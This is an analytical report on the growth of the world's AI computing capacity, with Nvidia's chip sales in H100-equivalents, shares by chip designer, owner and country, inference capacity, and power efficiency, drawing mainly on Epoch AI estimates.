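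Growth rates are easier to compare than totals. Trade under the three codes rose 65 percent from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, while Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's chip sales rose 89 percent in dollars. One would expect this gap if AI chips were the fastest-growing part of the wider category the codes cover, though some importers also bought early to avoid tariffs.

Surveys of data centers cover too little to confirm the world total. De Soyres and colleagues estimate that Epoch AI's database of large AI systems includes only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. The database is more useful for showing where capacity is located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found 75 percent of the surveyed performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United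 States and about 10 percent to China. The survey's figure for China is about one and a half times the sales estimate, and secrecy and smuggling make both less reliable than the American figures.

### From chips sold to computing available

A count of sales overstates the computing power in use because new chips take time to install. Buyers may have to wait for buildings, power or cooling, and Epoch AI notes that some chips may never go into service. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists deployed Nvidia GPUs separately from those that owners are installing or have only announced.

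The gap between chips sold and chips running depends on how fast the stock is growing. If the total number of H100e sold grows 2.5-fold a year and every chip takes three months to install, the running stock is about 20 percent smaller than the total sold. A six-month delay makes it 37 percent smaller. At 30 percent annual growth, a three-month delay makes it only 6 percent smaller. A constant delay does not change the growth rate, but a lengthening delay would make running capacity grow more slowly than the total sold.

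Retirement works the other way: it matters more when growth is slow. Epoch AI considers a lifetime of three to six years likely but does not subtract old chips. Suppose that sales, measured in H100e, have always grown G-fold a year and that every chip works for exactly L years. The total ever sold also grows G-fold a year, so L years ago it was smaller by a factor of G^L. All the chips in that earlier total have now retired, which gives:

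retired share of all chips ever sold = 1 ÷ G^L

| Lifetime | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales grow 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 years | 3 percent | 35 percent |
| 6 years | 0.4 percent | 21 percent |

The actual sales data support the same conclusion. Nvidia's 2022 sales in Epoch AI's dataset come to about 270,000 H100e. Even if owners had scrapped all those chips by the end of 2025, the world's stock of roughly 20 million H100e would have been only a little over 1 percent smaller.

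The percentages in the table also give the share of current sales needed to replace retiring chips. At 30 percent growth and a three-year lifetime, almost half of new computing power would go toward replacement. After a slowdown, this share would rise gradually, because retirements depend on sales several years earlier. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 30 percent a year and chips lasted four years, the share would take four years to reach 35 percent. Epoch AI's decision to ignore retirement is therefore safe for now but would cause a serious error a few years after a slowdown.

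Chips run below their peak speed, but this affects the growth rate only if the share of peak speed they achieve changes. If chips always achieved 40 percent of their peak, useful capacity would be 60 percent smaller than rated capacity but would grow at the same rate. If that share fell from 40 to 30 percent in a year when rated capacity grew 2.5 times, useful capacity would grow only about 1.9 times.

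Comparisons between different chips are less reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, but it measured that power by rated speed, which may not reflect performance in use. Peak ratings can also miss improvements. The H200 has 76 percent more memory than the H100, and the B300 has 50 percent more than the B200, yet Epoch AI assigns both chips in each pair the same H100e value.

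## Does Nvidia make more in a year than in all its earlier history?

The AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025 can perform about 1.7 times as many operations per second as all the AI chips it had sold before. But Nvidia sold fewer chips in 2025 than in all previous years combined, and the two totals are nearly equal when measured in processor dies or dollars. In 2026, Nvidia will probably again sell more computing power than in all previous years combined, but by a smaller margin.

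### How fast output must grow

Suppose that output grows by the same factor g every year and that this year's output is x. Last year's output was then x/g, the output of the year before was x/g², and so on. Adding up all the earlier years gives:

earlier output = x/g + x/g² + x/g³ + … = x ÷ (g − 1)

Multiplying both sides by g − 1 gives the rule:

this year's output = (g − 1) × all earlier output

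| Growth in output | This year's output relative to all earlier output |
|---|---|
| 35 percent a year (g = 1.35) | 0.35 |
| Doubling every year (g = 2) | 1 |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.5 |
| 3.3 times a year | 2.3 |

A year's output exceeds all earlier output only if output more than doubles every year. At 35 percent growth, the middle of the range often quoted for cloud infrastructure, a year's output is only about a third of all earlier output. The cloud figure and the claim about Nvidia can both be true only because they measure different things.

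The rule assumes steady growth over a long history, and Nvidia's growth has been uneven. A simpler test for a single year, which works at any growth rate, is whether the total ever produced more than doubled during that year. If it did, the year's output exceeded all earlier output. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so the industry added about twice as much as it had at the start of the year. The 2.6-fold growth in the year to autumn 2026 means that additions were about 1.6 times the earlier stock. The claim is therefore true of AI chips in general, not just Nvidia's.

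The answer also depends on how far back the records go. If output grew by 35 percent a year but the records covered only three earlier years, the latest year would appear to equal 59 percent of all earlier output instead of 35 percent. With 2.7-fold annual growth, the same gap would raise the figure only from 1.7 to 1.8 times earlier output, because so little was produced in the missing years.

### Nvidia's record in H100-equivalents

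The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales table covers Nvidia's AI chips from the end of January 2022 to 26 October 2025. Its quarterly estimates add up to 0.27 million H100e in 2022, 1.10 million in 2023, 3.32 million in 2024 and 6.69 million in 2025 up to late October. The 2025 figure is already higher than the 4.69 million total for the three earlier years. If sales were spread evenly within each quarter, 2025 sales passed that total in August.

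Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $15.5 billion on B200s, $32.0 billion on B300s and $0.6 billion on Hopper chips in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing by their respective prices of $37,000, $43,000 and $26,000 gives about 1.19 million chips, or 2.96 million H100e. The data visualization site Voronoi also gives 2.96 million, but it may well use the same estimates. Including that quarter, Nvidia's total for 2025 is about 8.93 million H100e.

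An older series from Epoch AI covers the years before 2022 and tracks the combined speed of Nvidia's chips by generation. At the start of 2022 the total was about 4.2 × 10^20 operations per second. Almost three-quarters of this came from Ampere, the generation of the A100, and nearly all the rest from its predecessor, Volta. Chips older than Volta added less than 1 percent.

Converting this total to H100e depends on the number format. The series appears to use 16-bit operations, of which an H100 can do about 0.99 × 10^15 per second. On that basis, its Hopper figure for late 2024 corresponds to about three million H100s, reasonably close to the newer table, while 8-bit operations would give only half as many. Assuming 16-bit operations, Nvidia's sales before 2022 come to about 0.42 million H100e, less than it sold in a single quarter of 2024.

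The next table includes that amount in earlier output. Its chip counts are based on converting all 0.42 million H100e to A100s, which gives about 1.3 million chips. This is somewhat too low, since Volta chips were slower than A100s.

| Year | H100e sold | All earlier H100e | Ratio | Chips sold | All earlier chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.10 million | 0.69 million | 1.6 | 1.29 million | 2.1 million | 0.6 |
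| 2024 | 3.32 million | 1.78 million | 1.9 | 3.84 million | 3.4 million | 1.1 |
| 2025 | 8.93 million | 5.11 million | 1.7 | 4.46 million | 7.2 million | 0.6 |

The answer for 2023 is the least certain because it depends on which series is right. In the older series, Nvidia added about 0.55 million H100e in 2022, twice the newer estimate, and its additions in 2023 were only about 0.9 times the earlier stock. That series also seems to subtract some retired chips, which lowers the ratio slightly.

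Such differences don't change the answer for 2025. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for Nvidia's main chips extend from about 15 percent below the central estimate to 18 percent above it. Even if the 2025 figure were at the bottom of that range and every earlier year's at the top, it would still be about 1.3 times the total for all earlier years.

Known errors also do little to weaken the claim. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a bug that made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, so it counted too few chips. Fixing it raised the Hopper count above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same total. The larger known discrepancy is that the model counts fewer Blackwells than Jensen Huang's figure. Most Blackwells counted up to October 2025 were sold that year, so correcting the undercount would probably raise the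 ratio for 2025.

### Faster chips, not more of them

Nvidia's output grew about threefold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, measured in H100e, but for different reasons. The growth can be split into the number of chips and the average speed of each:

| Year | Growth in chips | Growth in speed per chip | Growth in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 2024 | 3.0 times | 1.02 times | 3.0 times |
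| 2025 | 1.2 times | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |

The timing follows Nvidia's product generations. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the A100 first shipped in June 2020, the H100 in late 2022 and the first Blackwells in late 2024. During 2023 the H100 replaced the A100, which is about a third as fast. In 2024 Nvidia sold three times as many chips as in 2023, but most were still from the H100's generation, Hopper, and the slow H20s it sold to China offset much of the gain from the first Blackwells. In 2025 Blackwell took over, and the average chip Nvidia sold was equivalent to two H100s.

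A new generation can therefore keep the claim true in H100e even when the number of chips barely rises. Each year's ratio also depends on when new generations launch. If the Blackwells sold in late 2024 had arrived a few months later, the ratio would have been lower for 2024 and higher for 2025.

### Dies, packages, watts and dollars

The number of chips also depends on whether a Blackwell package, which holds two large processor dies, counts as one GPU or two. A Hopper package holds only one such die, and Nvidia has counted dies when comparing the two generations.

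In March 2025, Nvidia compared the 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs ordered by the four largest American cloud companies with the 1.3 million Hopper GPUs they had bought in 2024. In October, Huang compared six million Blackwell dies with the four million Hopper GPUs shipped over that generation's lifetime. The 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs in the March comparison also appear to be dies.

| Comparison | Hopper GPUs | Blackwell dies | Blackwell packages | Blackwell H100e |
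|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four large cloud companies | 1.3 million | 3.6 million | 1.8 million | 4.6 million |
| All shipments outside China through October 2025 | 4 million | 6 million | 3 million | 7.6 million |

In the October comparison, Nvidia had shipped 50 percent more Blackwell dies than Hopper dies, but 25 percent fewer packages. The Blackwells' total computing power was almost twice that of the Hoppers.

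These figures are probably the closest Nvidia has come to saying that it makes more in a year than in all its earlier history. Blackwell had been shipping for only about a year by October 2025, and six million against four million is easy to remember. But the comparison covers only two generations. It leaves out the A100 and earlier chips, as well as the Hoppers made for China, and it counts Hoppers sold in 2025 as earlier sales.

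The next table applies the full test to 2025 in four units. The last column adds the estimated 1.3 million A100s to represent sales before 2022.

| Unit | 2022 to 2024 | 2025 | Ratio | Ratio with earlier sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (packages) | 5.90 million | 4.46 million | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| Processor dies | 6.10 million | 7.69 million | 1.26 | 1.0 |
| Rated power of the chips | 3.6 GW | 4.9 GW | 1.34 | 1.2 |
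| H100e | 4.69 million | 8.93 million | 1.90 | 1.7 |

It is unclear whether Nvidia makes more dies in a year than in all its earlier history. The ratio is 1.03 before rounding, but replacing some of the assumed A100s with a larger number of slower Volta chips could bring it below 1.

The comparison is also close in dollars. Nvidia's computing revenue was $152.5 billion in the three fiscal years from February 2022 to January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. Buyers spent $48 billion on its chips in the last calendar quarter of 2025. Using that figure as a rough substitute for the final fiscal quarter would bring the year to about $159 billion, slightly more than the three earlier years together. But 1.3 million A100s at $12,000 each would add about $16 billion to earlier sales, which would make the earlier total larger.

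Revenue grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips offer more for the money. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips bought in 2025, from all designers, gave 91 percent more performance per dollar on average than those bought in 2024.

### If gaming GPUs count too

These figures cover only AI chips. Nvidia has also sold graphics chips for gaming since the 1990s, in far larger numbers, and people run AI models on some of them. A literal reading of "all its earlier history" would include the gaming chips.

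The claim is false if it refers to the number of chips Nvidia makes. A product that sells at a steady rate for ten years sells only a ninth as many units in the tenth year as in the previous nine combined, and a few million AI chips are too few to make up the difference.

In computing power the answer is less obvious, since most gaming GPUs are much slower than an H100, and older ones are slower still. The AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025 exceeded all its earlier AI chips by about 3.8 million H100e. Including gaming GPUs would reverse this result if the total computing power of those sold before 2025 exceeded that of those sold in 2025 by more than this amount. For example, if the average gaming GPU of recent years had a tenth of an H100's speed and Nvidia sold 20 million a year, each year's sales would amount to two million H100e. Three earlier years of sales would then exceed those of 2025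 by four million H100e, enough to make the claim false.

That calculation is hypothetical, but it shows that the claim is safe only if it specifies "AI chips". Few of these gaming cards could be used in a data center, so it is reasonable to leave them out when the subject is capacity for large AI models.

### 2026 and the arrival of Rubin

Nvidia sold a total of 14.0 million H100e through 2025. To sell more in 2026 than in all earlier years combined, as it did in 2025, it has to increase annual sales by more than 57 percent. Sales don't have to double because earlier growth was so fast. If one year's output was r times all earlier output, the next year's has to be more than 1 + 1/r times as large to exceed the new total.

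Nvidia's revenue suggests that it will succeed. The Next Web reports that the company had data center revenue of $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter. The $89 billion is almost twice what its data center business earned in the whole fiscal year that ended in January 2024. Little of it came from China. The H200s that Nvidia began shipping there under a new US license accounted for less than 1 percent, or fewer than 35,000 chips at $26,000 each. Nvidia assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast.

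If all the hardware sold as part of the $89 billion was B300s at $43,000 each, Nvidia sold about 1.6 to 1.7 million chips in the quarter, or 4.0 to 4.4 million H100e. This rough estimate assumes that computing made up 80 to 85 percent of data center revenue, as it has in recent years, and that hardware made up 95 to 99 percent of computing revenue, as Epoch AI assumes.

A cautious estimate of output in 2026 is 15 million H100e, assuming 2.96 million in the first quarter, the late-2025 figure, and 4.0 million in each of the other three. A more generous estimate is almost 19 million, assuming 3.7 million in the first quarter, 4.4 million in the second and 5.3 million in each of the last two, in line with the $108 billion forecast. The year's output would then be 1.1 to 1.3 times all earlier output, down from 1.7 times in 2025. Counted in chips, the ratio would be only 0.5 to 0.6.

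Prices are the main weakness of this estimate. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 between $38,000 and $49,000. At the top of that range, the cautious estimate would fall slightly short of 14 million.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, could instead raise the total. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch*, Huang said that Nvidia was on track to deliver Rubin in about the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI found no Rubin sales in Nvidia's results through July, so the new chips can affect only the later part of the year. If Rubin offers more computing power per dollar than the B300, the estimate for those months is too low.

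The lower the ratio is in one year, the more output must grow in the next year to pass the test again. If the ratio is 1.1 to 1.3 in 2026, Nvidia would have to increase its output by a factor of roughly 1.75 to 1.95 in 2027. Its output is estimated to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 in 2026. The same growth in 2027 would be enough at the high end of that range but not at the low end.

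## How fast is the world's AI computing capacity growing?

The total AI computing power sold each quarter by the large chip designers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since the start of 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so estimates that include that year are higher. The stock of AI chips about tripled in 2025, to around 20 million H100 equivalents, and grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026. All these figures come from Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm one another.

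### Why the starting year matters

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the H100e sold in each quarter since 2022. It found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The method finds the straight line that best fits the logarithm of quarterly sales:

ln(H100e sold in a quarter) = a + b × time in years

The annual growth factor is e^b, so 3.3-fold growth means that b is about 1.19. Epoch AI fitted the line to sales, which are a flow, but presented the result as growth in total computing capacity, which is a stock. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of 2.5 also describes quarterly sales, but it starts in 2024.

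The next table shows the same calculation on the January data with three starting dates. Each fit ends in the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter with complete figures for Nvidia and Google.

| First quarter in the fit | Growth a year, all designers | Growth a year, Nvidia and Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 3.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 times | 3.4 times |
| Q1 2024 | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |

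For all designers, the growth rate falls from 3.9 to 2.7 when the starting year moves from 2022 to 2024. The published rate of 3.3 may be lower than 3.9 because it includes quarters with incomplete data. Adding the partial quarters at the beginning and end of the table lowers the 3.9 to 3.4.

Part of the apparent slowdown comes from a change in coverage, because figures for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect, since the three companies made up less than 10 percent of the total for all chips sold by early 2024. But they supplied about 25 percent of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year, so adding them in 2024 makes a trend line that starts in 2022 too steep. With only Nvidia and Google included, the growth rate still falls, but by less.

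The 90 percent interval is based on how far the quarters scatter around a single line. It therefore assumes that growth was steady throughout, so it isn't enough to decide which rate to use.

Growth in 2023 was exceptional. Nvidia sold 5.8 times as much computing power in the last quarter of that year as in the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for computing capacity just as the H100 arrived. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's computing revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion the following year. At the prices Epoch uses, buyers got about 50 percent more computing power per dollar from an H100 than from an A100.

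A longer record suggests the recent rate is closer to normal. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 until Hopper chips made up most of it. That series measures accumulated computing power and covers only one company, so the comparison is rough.

Some of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for instance when Nvidia sells them to a server maker.

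### Is growth still slowing?

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has continued to slow since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant. The slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia's results through July 2026 included no sales of its new Rubin chips.

Sales by Nvidia and Google show what happened before the previous change of chip generation. The last row of the table adds Broadcom's TPU shipments to the previous section's rough estimate for Nvidia, and compares the combined figure with the same three months of 2025.

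| Period | H100e sold by Nvidia and Google | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.69 million | 5.9 times |
| Q2 2024 | 0.82 million | 3.4 times |
| Q3 2024 | 1.02 million | 2.6 times |
| Q4 2024 | 1.52 million | 2.9 times |
| Q1 2025 | 2.14 million | 3.1 times |
| Q2 2025 | 2.52 million | 3.1 times |
| Q3 2025 | 3.17 million | 3.1 times |
| May to July 2026 | 6.0 to 6.4 million | 2.2 to 2.3 times |

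Growth fell to 2.6-fold in the third quarter of 2024, just before the first Blackwells shipped, and then recovered to about threefold. The slower growth of mid-2026 comes at the same point in the product cycle, so a lull between chip generations is a reasonable explanation, though a single earlier case is weak evidence. If growth is still near 2.2-fold after several quarters of Rubin sales, the slowdown is probably lasting.

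Spending and prices also suggest rapid growth. Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year and that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives about 2.2-fold annual growth in computing power. A new generation of chips can bring a larger gain. At Epoch's prices, the B200 and B300 provide about 50 to 70 percent more computing power per dollar than the H100, so the same growth in spending would buy 2.5 to 2.9 times as much computing power during a switch from Hopper to Blackwell.

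The pace at which customers can deploy chips may also limit growth. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could ship "significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers could deploy them in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

The stock's growth has slowed from threefold in 2025 to a more recent 2.6-fold, but this is not evidence that sales growth has slowed further. Suppose the stock was 1 at the start of 2025 and 3 at the end, so that sales that year were 2. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, they reach 5 in 2026 and bring the stock to 8, a 2.7-fold increase. The following year, the stock grows 2.6-fold. Its growth rate keeps falling toward 2.5-fold while sales growth stays constant.

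### Google's growing share

Nvidia has kept a little under two-thirds of the market since 2024, while Google has gained on its smaller rivals. The table uses Epoch AI's January data, with Amazon's Trainium2 figures scaled down to match the 1.4 million chips the company later disclosed.

| Designer | H100e sold, 2024 | Share | H100e sold, January to September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.32 million | 64 percent | 5.97 million | 65 percent |
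| Google | 0.73 million | 14 percent | 1.86 million | 20 percent |
| Amazon | 0.38 million | 7 percent | 0.54 million | 6 percent |
| AMD | 0.55 million | 11 percent | 0.47 million | 5 percent |
| Huawei | 0.18 million | 3 percent | 0.40 million | 4 percent |

Sales of Google's chips have since grown further relative to Nvidia's. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, reaching two million H100e in the quarter that ended on August 2, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly half of the estimate for Nvidia over roughly the same months. A year earlier, Google's sales were about a third of Nvidia's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, name the jump in TPU shipments as one contributor to the recent growth in world capacity.

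The number of TPUs rose by only about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000. Faster chips account for the rest of the increase in computing power, so the estimate depends on which versions Broadcom shipped. This has caused large errors before. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly about how quickly Google moves to new TPU versions. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5 percent, but its estimate of their computing power by 36 percent.

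### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than ownership of data center capacity in general, of which about 21 hyperscalers held 48 percent. Google had about a quarter of the AI total, equivalent to five million H100 chips, and Meta had about a tenth.

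Computing capacity outside the five hyperscalers grew more than sixfold in under two years, from roughly 0.9 million H100e in early 2024, when the world's stock was about 2.5 million, to 5.8 million by the end of 2025. The hyperscalers' capacity grew about ninefold over the same period.

The companies that develop the leading AI models often rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

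| Developer | H100e in use | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together these come to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of running capacity if 16 million H100e were in operation. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. However, the share would be 51 percent if only 12 million H100e were running. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

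A single developer's growth is a poor guide to the world's. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, or roughly fourfold a year, partly because it rented a larger share of existing capacity. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's capacity between them and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Within five years they use about 80 percent of the world's capacity, and after that they can grow little faster than the total.

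### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent. Individual sites differ even more. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

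China's share of new chips appears to have fallen as the United States tightened its export rules. In the January data from Epoch AI, the chips Nvidia made for China accounted for 11 percent of the computing power sold in 2023. Those chips and Huawei's together made up 6 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in the first nine months of 2025. The data have no Huawei figures for 2023, so the real fall was probably steeper. These shares leave out smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers, which may help explain why they are below the 10 percent estimate.

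Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. BIS, the US agency that administers export controls, targeted this practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

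The rule may change who uses the chips more than where they are. If a data center in a third country replaces a Chinese customer with an American one, the chips stay in place and each country's share of computing capacity doesn't change. If the data center's owner cancels an order, another buyer will probably take the chips, because supply is tight. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year. The rule is more likely to redistribute capacity than to slow its growth worldwide, although it is too recent for sales data to show any effect.

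### Capacity for running models

The world's inference capacity has grown faster than these totals suggest. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, inference capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6-fold. If the older chips supply one unit of each kind of capacity, the chips added during the year supply 1.6 units of 8-bit computing and 3.6 units of inference. This implies that the new chips provide 2.25 times as much inference capacity per H100e as the older ones.

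Memory accounts for part of this. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a chip uses each number it fetches from memory many times, and the speed of arithmetic limits how fast it processes the prompt. But the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read its stored numbers, called weights, from memory again for each token.

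Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so one pass through the weights takes:

500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

An answer of 1,000 tokens then takes at least 0.87 seconds, and faster arithmetic would not shorten it. Operators serve many users at once because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, memory speed remains the limit until about 870 users share the rack.

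The chips must also store the model's intermediate results for each user's text so far. For an 8,000-token prompt, these take up about 280 megabytes. An agent working on a large software project may have a 128,000-token prompt, which needs 16 times as much memory, or about 4.5 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with the shorter prompts but only 500 million with the longer ones.

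H100e does not measure some improvements in inference capacity. A rack of B300s has the same H100e value as a rack of B200s, but it has more inference capacity because it holds 20.7 terabytes of fast memory instead of 13.4 and does 4-bit arithmetic 50 percent faster.

Links between chips matter because a large model does not fit on one chip. Each GPU in the GB200 rack has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K2.6's weights have to be divided among several. Those GPUs exchange results for every token, and slow links leave them idle. H100 servers commonly join eight GPUs, whereas Blackwell racks join 72. The index described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for these links.

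An earlier Epoch AI projection, from May 2026, was lower, with inference capacity growing 3.4-fold a year. It assumed that computing power would also grow 3.4-fold a year and memory speed 4.1-fold, and found that the faster growth in memory speed made little difference over the long run. The model covered only Blackwell racks and did not treat links between chips separately. The 4.6-fold increase also includes a one-time gain from moving to much larger groups of linked chips, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

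## Why do megawatts grow so much more slowly than computing power?

The world's AI computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, while hyperscale data center capacity, measured in megawatts, has grown by little more than 20 percent. Part of the gap comes from better chips, which do roughly a third more operations per watt each year. Even so, the power AI chips need has been roughly doubling every year. The larger part of the gap comes from ordinary servers, which together still use more electricity than AI servers, and whose use hardly grows.

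### Power times efficiency

A simple identity connects the two units:

operations per second = watts × operations per second per watt

If AI chips use twice as much power as a year earlier and each watt does 1.34 times as many operations, computing power grows by a factor of 2 × 1.34, or about 2.7.

Those two rates come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which has the longest public record of both. Its dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each of which was at least 1 percent as fast as the fastest AI system at the time it began operating. The growth rates come from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started.

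| Quantity, leading AI systems | Growth a year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.5 times | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Operations per second per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Operations per second per watt | 1.34 times | 1.25 to 1.43 |

The 2.5-fold growth can be split into chips and speed per chip (1.6 × 1.6 = 2.6) or into power and efficiency (2.0 × 1.34 = 2.7). The products differ slightly because each trend was fitted separately and the results were rounded. The study's 13-month doubling time for power implies 1.9-fold growth a year, which brings the second product down to 2.5.

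Power grew about 1.9-fold a year and the number of chips 1.6-fold, so power per chip rose by about 20 percent a year. Higher power draw therefore accounted for more than a third of the yearly gain in speed per chip, and better efficiency accounted for the rest.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes 43 percent of Meta's capacity, less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's capacity. These gaps matter less for a trend among the largest systems, but even there the dataset includes only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

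Owners reported power for 15 percent of the systems, and the study calculated it for the rest. It multiplied the chips' rated power by the number of chips, by 2.03 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and by a factor for cooling and electrical losses. Because the 2.03 never changes, the efficiency trend largely reflects the specifications on chipmakers' data sheets.

Comparing two individual machines gives a slower rate of efficiency growth. Summit, a US government system that led in January 2019, needed 13 megawatts. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025 and needed about 300. Colossus was 57 times as fast with 23 times the power, so efficiency rose 2.5-fold in six years, or about 16 percent a year. Two machines are weaker evidence than a set of 57, but the result suggests that 1.34 is not a cautious estimate.

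### Efficiency from one chip to the next

Dividing a chip's rated power by its speed in H100e gives the watts it needs to do the work of one H100. The ratings below come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,670 |
| Nvidia A100 | 1,270 |
| Google TPU v5p | 1,160 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 910 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 740 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 550 |
| Nvidia B200 | 475 |
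| Google TPU v7 | 410 |

The H100 does 1.8 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the A100, and the B200 does 1.5 times as many as the H100. Efficiency rose by an average of about 25 percent a year between the A100's launch in mid-2020 and the B200's in late 2024. It then fell with the B300, which improves on the B200 in other ways but needs 200 watts more for the same computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e).

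Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the computing power sold by all designers in Epoch AI's table grew 2.9-fold and the chips' rated power grew 1.9-fold, so the mix of chips sold became 1.5 times as efficient. This calculation leaves out Amazon's Trainium1, for which the table has no power rating, and scales down Trainium2 to match Amazon's disclosure. Some of the gain came from the collapse in sales of the H20, the least efficient chip in the table above, and not from better engineering. Without the H20, efficiency rose 1.4-fold.

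Chip ratings also exclude savings in the rest of the server. With the study's factor of 2.03, an H100 and its share of other equipment need about 1,420 watts, so a gigawatt of IT load supports roughly 700,000 H100e. The same gigawatt supports about 480,000 B200s, or 1.2 million H100e. The B200s therefore provide 1.7 times as much computing per gigawatt, compared with 1.5 times for the chips alone, because their servers and networks add proportionally less power.

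Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses this conversion to estimate how many chips OpenAI has, because OpenAI has published its power capacity in megawatts but not its number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match Nvidia's sales mix for that year, then divides the added megawatts by the server power each chip needs. Each year's additions must be converted separately because capacity added in 2023 still powers chips from that year.

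More efficient buildings explain little of the gap. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an AI data center drew 1.22 watts for every watt used by its computing equipment in 2019 and 1.10 in 2025, an improvement of under 2 percent a year. The ratio cannot fall below 1, so at most another 10 percent can be gained. Older company server rooms could improve more. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7 percent of electricity use in an efficient hyperscale data center and over 30 percent in a less efficient enterprise one.

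### How fast AI's own power use grows

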